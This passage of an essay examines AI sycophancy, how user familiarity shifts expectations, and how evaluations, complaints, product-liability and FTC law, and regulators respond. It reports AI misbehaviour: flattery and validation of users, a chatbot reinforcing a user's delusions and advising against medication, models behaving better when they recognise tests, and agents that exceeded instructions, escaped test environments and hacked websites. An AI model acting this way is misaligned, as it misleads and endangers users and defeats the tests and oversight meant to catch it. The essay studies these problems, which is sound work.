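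The result can also depend on which earlier model a company uses for comparison. On OpenAI's test of whether people can trick a model into helping with harmful requests, GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant but better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI reported both comparisons and said it would look into the decline, but a less open company could have reported only the improvement over GPT-5.

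OpenAI had also removed the questions that all its earlier models had answered safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but if a later model starts to fail one of those questions, the shortened test won't show it.

Users may object even when a new model matches the old one on most tests. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative feedback on Astra, including the complaint that it struggles to work out what the user wants. The post quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this. That could mean making them better at understanding requests, or making them warmer.

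### Rules that go against users' tastes

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules allow less flattery than they would if the companies simply wrote down what users like or are used to. OpenAI's line about a "firm sounding board" dates from February 2025, two months before the flattering update. The Decoder described it as a response to criticism that AI was too agreeable. OpenAI made its written standard stricter even though people had already been using agreeable assistants for more than two years.

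Both companies' rules against flattery and needless caveats also conflict with what people choose in experiments. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to pick one of three chatbots, more than half chose the sycophantic one. Chatbot Arena voters liked answers with ethical disclaimers about as much as ordinary ones.

The companies partly side with users on refusals. They object to overly cautious refusals, which users have encountered for years and never liked. But they still require some refusals, whereas participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues liked full answers best even when the person asking had a harmful motive.

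This is good evidence that familiar behavior doesn't automatically become the official standard. Experience may still have an influence, since the critics OpenAI was responding to had presumably used assistants themselves and may have become more demanding as a result.

A sound rule can also go wrong when a company turns it into a score. Companies sometimes have a language model grade answers against a list of criteria during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favor sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with criteria that emphasized these values and, separately, with criteria that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher with the criteria that emphasized the values. The effect was modest even though the researchers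 had chosen the values to produce it, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

### Holding a standard still

A standard is useful against drift only if it stays the same when models and users change. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. The Spec is a better reference than the previous model, but Guo and Wolfe call it "a living document", so a model's score can rise because the rules have changed.

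In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed its Model Spec much better than its best system from the previous May, and said that policy changes might explain some of the difference. A company can separate the effect of new rules from the effect of a better model by testing the old model against the new rules. Suppose the old model scores 70 under the old rules and 76 under the new ones, and the new model scores 82 under the new ones. Half of the 12-point improvement then came from the change in the rules.

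Cheng, Yu and colleagues used answers written by people as their standard. When asked for advice, the 11 models they tested validated the user 72% of the time on average, compared with 22% for people. The human answers stay the same even if the public gets used to being validated. GPT-4o validated users 56 percentage points more often than people did. GPT-5 looks like a clear improvement by comparison, but it still validated users 44 points more often than people did.

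A company can also adopt the wrong standard. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments they took from Reddit reflect mainly Western and American norms. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes their test for counting warmth as sycophancy. Cold replies written to get low sycophancy scores passed the test, but most failed a separate check of whether the validation was appropriate. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, the models stopped validating people even when they should have. A company that trained only for a low score could end up with an assistant that is cold to people who need comfort.

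Another option is an absolute limit, which doesn't depend on earlier models. If the company in the example above refused to release any model that flattered people in more than 15% of test replies, it would have to stop at version 3. A 25% limit would allow all five versions, so the effect of a limit depends heavily on who picks the number and how easily they can change it later.

OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the rules that rank highest in its Spec. This protects those rules if users become more tolerant of bad behavior, but it also slows improvements to them if users become more demanding.

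Even a fixed test with a fixed limit can fail if a model recognizes that it is being tested. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves better during tests could keep the same score for years while users got used to worse behavior.

Checking real conversations reduces that risk. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes a study in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy when people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One criterion was whether Claude gave "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". By that standard, praise for the café plan is equally sycophantic whether the brother or his sister receives it, even though he expects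 it. To know whether Claude was becoming less sycophantic, Anthropic would need to keep the classifier and its criteria the same from year to year, or rescore old conversations whenever it changed them.

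## Complaints, regulators and legal tests of what people may expect

Users can also take an objection to a regulator or a court, but very few do. In the United States they can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that the agency received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year, when about 700 million people, many of them outside the United States, were using it each week.

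### Who complains, and about what

Some of the complaints, such as trouble canceling a subscription or money lost to fake ChatGPT sites, had little to do with how an assistant behaves. Other people blamed bad advice for making a puppy sick and for skin burns suffered while cleaning a washing machine. The most alarming complaints came from people who said ChatGPT had fed delusions, including one who stayed awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination.

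FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many concerned usage limits and unanswered requests for support. FedScoop could not verify the complaints. The FTC doesn't respond to each one, but a spokesperson said the agency uses them to decide where to direct its investigators.

None of the complaints the two outlets quoted was about everyday compliments, routine caveats or an ordinary refusal. They mentioned a chatbot agreeing with a user only where this had gone badly wrong, and the user was not always the one who complained. A woman in Utah complained on behalf of her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was telling him that his parents were dangerous and that he should not take his medication. A user in Florida described regular conversations that felt like intimacy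 and spiritual guidance, and complained only after deciding that none of it was real.

Someone in Washington state complained to the FTC that ChatGPT had stopped agreeing with them. They said it had spent most of an hour confirming that they were not hallucinating, then told them its earlier assurances might have been wrong. They wrote that this "violated reasonable user expectations". Other people told the FTC how much they missed GPT-4o, so the agency has received requests to bring back a chatbot's familiar manner as well as to stop harmful behavior.

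A fault that people don't notice, or that they enjoy, will produce few complaints however common it is. Suppose a million people encounter each of two faults, refusals and flattery, and 90% notice the refusals but only 5% notice the flattery. Half of those who notice a fault mind it, and one in 10,000 of those who mind writes to the FTC. The FTC would then receive 45 complaints about refusals and two or three about flattery. An official who went by the count would think refusals were about 18 times as common as flattery.

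These figures are invented, and a simpler explanation for the lack of complaints about compliments is that most compliments do no harm worth reporting. The complaint files can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they contain nothing from people who never complained.

### What people expect and what they are entitled to expect

Several legal tests refer directly to expectations. A court can try to establish what people do expect, which may change as they get used to AI assistants, or it can decide what they are entitled to expect. The second approach lets a judge hold a company to a higher standard than its users do.

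The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, takes the second approach. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts are supposed to consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular victim thought. A company therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that the brother in the café example knew about the flattery.

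An earlier directive, from 1985, had much the same test, which an English court applied in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no way to screen for it. The judge still held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, because it had neither known about the risk nor accepted it.

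Under that reasoning, familiarity can still affect what people are entitled to expect. People know that knives cut and that alcohol makes them drunk, so they are not entitled to expect otherwise. A company could argue that flattery has also become a known and accepted risk. That argument would be weaker if users knew about the flattery but had never accepted it, or if they recognized compliments as flattery but not agreement with their delusions.

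The new directive also limits what more demanding users can claim. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a user couldn't win by showing only that a newer assistant is more candid. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Financial loss alone, like that of the woman who signed a ruinous lease, is not enough.

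Product liability law in the United States varies by state. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law, defines this consumer as someone with the knowledge common to the community. For example, whiskey is not defective just because it makes some people drunk. Under this test, familiarity can directly weaken a claim. If everyone knows that assistants agree too readily, a company can argue that an ordinary user would have expected it.

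Many states instead compare a design's risks with the cost of a safer one, and under that approach a well-known danger can still be a defect. California allows either test, but since *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its courts have reserved the expectations test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A court might find a language model too complicated for the expectations test.

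Courts have had little chance to decide how safe users would expect a chatbot to be. In a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that most of the claims could proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide the question.

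### The FTC's reasonable consumer

The FTC considers a company's claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains in a comment to the agency. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to matter to consumers' decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived, so it can act on a fault that nobody has complained about.

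In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy". The FTC was mainly concerned with undisclosed ideological aims. According to the draft, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers.

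But the FTC offered little evidence that people expect this. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the agency's main support was a figure showing that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. That figure may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the systems. Sayyed argues that under the FTC's own 1983 policy, the agency often needs surveys or similar evidence when a company has only implied a claim. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" may be too vague for a reasonable person to take literally.

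The FTC's test formally depends on what consumers actually expect, but officials may simply assume what that is. Here they assumed that consumers have high expectations. They did not conclude that people now expect companies to aim lower because they have met so many wrong answers. The draft distinguishes deliberate steering from ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits, which it does not treat as deceptive in the same way.

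Flattery only partly fits the proposal. A company that trains an assistant to please people, without telling them, is arguably steering it away from the most accurate answer. But the FTC's examples of steering are political, and Sayyed notes that the 1983 policy generally excludes subjective claims and honestly stated opinions. Praise such as "What a thoughtful plan" sounds like an opinion, but an assistant that says "the café will cover its rent" is making a claim that someone can check.

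Disclosure could also change the result. The law firm Reed Smith explains in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) that under the draft, companies could change what consumers expect by telling them clearly and repeatedly that an assistant puts other aims first. If a company disclosed in this way that its assistant flatters, its users would be more like the brother, and the same praise would be less likely to mislead them. OpenAI and Anthropic have done nearly the opposite by publishing rules against flattery, which give anyone who reads them good reason to expect candor.

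### How people decide what is reasonable

Ordinary people often decide what "reasonable" means, because they serve on juries. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked 48 people what amount would be reasonable for each of the 20 things that Bear and Knobe had used to study what people call normal. For 17 of the 20, the reasonable amount fell between the average and ideal amounts. The average had a weight of 0.57 and the ideal had a weight of 0.48.

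Another 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were on a jury. Their answers fell between the average and the ideal for 18 of the 20, and the average and the ideal each had a weight of 0.49. The legal setting may have made the average slightly less important, but the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

Tobia also tested 13 quantities closer to real disputes. People thought that criminal defendants wait 17 weeks for trial on average, that 7 weeks would be ideal, and that 10 would be reasonable. If the average and the ideal count equally on a log scale, the reasonable amount is the square root of one multiplied by the other:

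reasonable = √(average × ideal)

For the trial delay this gives √(17 × 7), or 10.9 weeks, close to what people said.

Suppose people think assistants open with a compliment in 4 replies out of 10, and that 2 in 10 would be ideal. The formula puts the reasonable level at 2.8, so the actual level is too high. If companies then double the compliments to 8 in 10 and the ideal stays the same, the reasonable level rises to 4. A company that kept its assistant at 4 throughout would go from unreasonable to reasonable because its competitors moved further from the ideal.

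Tobia did not test whether judgments shift this way over time. But the average may matter even more than the formula implies. In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that people's judgments of reasonable behavior consistently depended on what others do, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Tobia (2026) reviews the later research in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and still favors a blend of what people do and what they should do.

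Judges don't have to accept an industry's habits as the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge could likewise decide that AI companies have been too slow to make their assistants candid, even if every assistant on the market flattered its users.

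### Do expectations follow the law?

A legal test based on what people expect becomes circular if people come to expect whatever the law allows. American lawyers have worried about this for decades in privacy law. Under the Fourth Amendment, the police generally need a warrant to intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". A government could in theory announce more surveillance, wait for people to get used to it, and then argue that nobody expects privacy any more.

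Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested part of this theory. In *Riley v. California*, on June 25, 2014, the US Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision was unanimous, surprising and widely reported. The researchers surveyed American adults shortly before it and three times afterward. They asked whether an arrested person would reasonably expect the police to carry out eight kinds of phone search, and whether the police could do so without a warrant:

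| Timing | People surveyed | Expected privacy, from 1 to 5 | Phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expectations rose a little after the ruling, but only among the 40% who said they had heard of it, and a year later the rise had disappeared. Answers about physical searches, such as opening packages in a car, did not change significantly at any point. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that people's expectations are much more stable than judges and scholars had assumed.

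This is good evidence that one court decision doesn't reset what the public expects. By analogy, a new rule that a company publishes for its assistant, or that a regulator approves, probably won't change many users' expectations, because most people will never hear about it and many of those who do will forget.

The response to *Riley* is weaker evidence about the effects of daily exposure. Few people have the police search their phone, so most could learn about the ruling only from the news, while someone who uses an assistant every day keeps seeing how it behaves. Answers to Kugler and Strahilevitz's other questions suggest that expectations may erode as technology spreads. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much police actions would violate reasonable expectations of privacy. Over the two years, the rating fell from 4.03 to 3.75 for remotely switching on a laptop's webcam and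 from 2.67 to 2.47 for using face recognition at a public sporting event. The fall for webcams was larger than the brief rise that followed *Riley*.

Those declines did not begin right after the ruling, so *Riley* probably didn't cause them. People may have become used to cameras, or something in the news may have changed their minds. On other questions, such as tracking a car by GPS, their views hardly changed.

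The Supreme Court has also described a way to avoid this circularity. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it imagined the government announcing on national television that officers could enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said judges should in that case ask what people ought to be able to expect. In effect, judges would switch from predictive to normative expectations when the predictive ones have become unreliable.

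Judges seldom look at data on either kind of expectation. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) examined how lawyers and courts in privacy cases use research on what people expect, and found that few courts had embraced it. Without survey data, a judge has to guess and may rely on personal experience. If judges use assistants daily, their own baselines could affect the law even if the public's never do.

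### What regulators have done

Governments have acted on flattery and on chatbots that imitate friendship, mostly citing serious harm. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into the emotional and developmental risks that chatbots, especially companions, pose to children and teenagers. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited suicides and other deaths and asked for safeguards, including independent audits.

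The attorneys general condemned sycophancy by name in their letter after hundreds of millions of people had been using agreeable assistants, in many cases for years. Familiarity alone evidently doesn't make a behavior acceptable to officials. But they objected to agreement that ended in tragedy, so we can't infer what they thought of mild flattery, such as an assistant saying "Good question".

Psychiatrists had been raising the same concern. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin describes a chatbot that mirrors a user's beliefs as "a sort of echo chamber for one", in which delusions can grow. Experts who look for this pattern can recognize it when users do not, so the pressure they put on regulators doesn't depend on complaints.

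State laws on companion chatbots focus on self-harm and on people mistaking a program for a person. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. California's law, in force since January 2026, also covers suicidal thinking, but its general duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human applies only if a reasonable person would be misled.

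As people get used to fluent chatbots, a reasonable person may become less likely to mistake one for a human. California's disclosure duty would then apply less often, even if its text stayed the same, while New York's would apply as before. This seems to be one of the clearest ways familiarity could loosen an AI rule, although companion chatbots that talk more convincingly could instead make California's duty apply more often.

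China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. The rules would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to step in when users show signs of dependence. The draft treats attachment as a risk even when users enjoy it and would never complain.

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, assistants that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond human instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside websites. On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The agency would not say more, and the investigation had reportedly been under way for months, so the incidents may not have prompted it.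 The FTC issued subpoenas in October, and CBS News linked them to the incidents (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) argues that companies' liability under consumer protection law extends to what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan also notes that two years earlier Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, had opposed penalizing the maker of an AI writing tool for the fake reviews customers could produce with it. Ferguson said the FTC needed proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. A company whose own agent breaks into a stranger's website has a much weaker defense on that point, because the stranger never chose to use the agent and couldn't have learned to work around its habits.

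After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and into other systems, the European Commission also planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters (December 2026).

The European Commission had already placed ChatGPT under stricter rules because of how many people used it, regardless of what those users had come to tolerate. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The label applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it brings independent audits and duties to deal with broad risks, including risks to people shopping online.

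### Shocks or slow change?

Deaths, sudden incidents and expert warnings explain most of these actions better than the expectations people form through everyday use. Officials cited suicides and delusions when they wrote about sycophancy, and the laws on AI companions deal mainly with self-harm, children and deception. If officials had been responding to daily irritations, we would expect rules about needless caveats and unexplained refusals, which users dislike much more than flattery.

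The agent incidents are a poor test of the effect of familiarity, because nobody had got used to assistants that hack outside websites. A better test would be how officials respond if such incidents become routine. Effron's experiments suggest that people might condemn the behavior slightly less on the tenth report than on the first, but officials could also take ten reports as proof of a pattern and respond more forcefully.

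What people are used to may matter more for problems that never reach an official. No law limits how often an assistant may praise a bad plan. People may be too used to the praise to ask for a limit, or they may reasonably think the problem is too small for a law. Both explanations predict that there would be no such law, so counting laws can't show which is right.

Wide use has not made Americans content with AI in general. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. But the poll was about the pace of development, and people can worry about that while still enjoying an assistant's compliments. The results also combine people who use AI constantly with people who avoid it, so they don't show whether use makes people more or less worried.

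Users' attachment to an assistant might create pressure against regulation. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) studied 150 posts from the first 48 hours after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. About 78% of the 74 Japanese posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito argues that once people see an assistant as a companion, they take even a safety change as a loss, which leaves companies and regulators less time to intervene.

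The argument is plausible, given that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. But Naito did not measure attachment's "impact on regulatory acceptance", although the phrase is in the study's subtitle. The posts came from people who had chosen to write about GPT-4o, over 90% of them on X, and nobody asked them about regulation. Someone furious at OpenAI for removing a model might still welcome a law that required more notice. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask attached and unattached users of the same assistant whether a regulator should be able to order a change in its behavior, and then tell some of them that the change would make it less warm.
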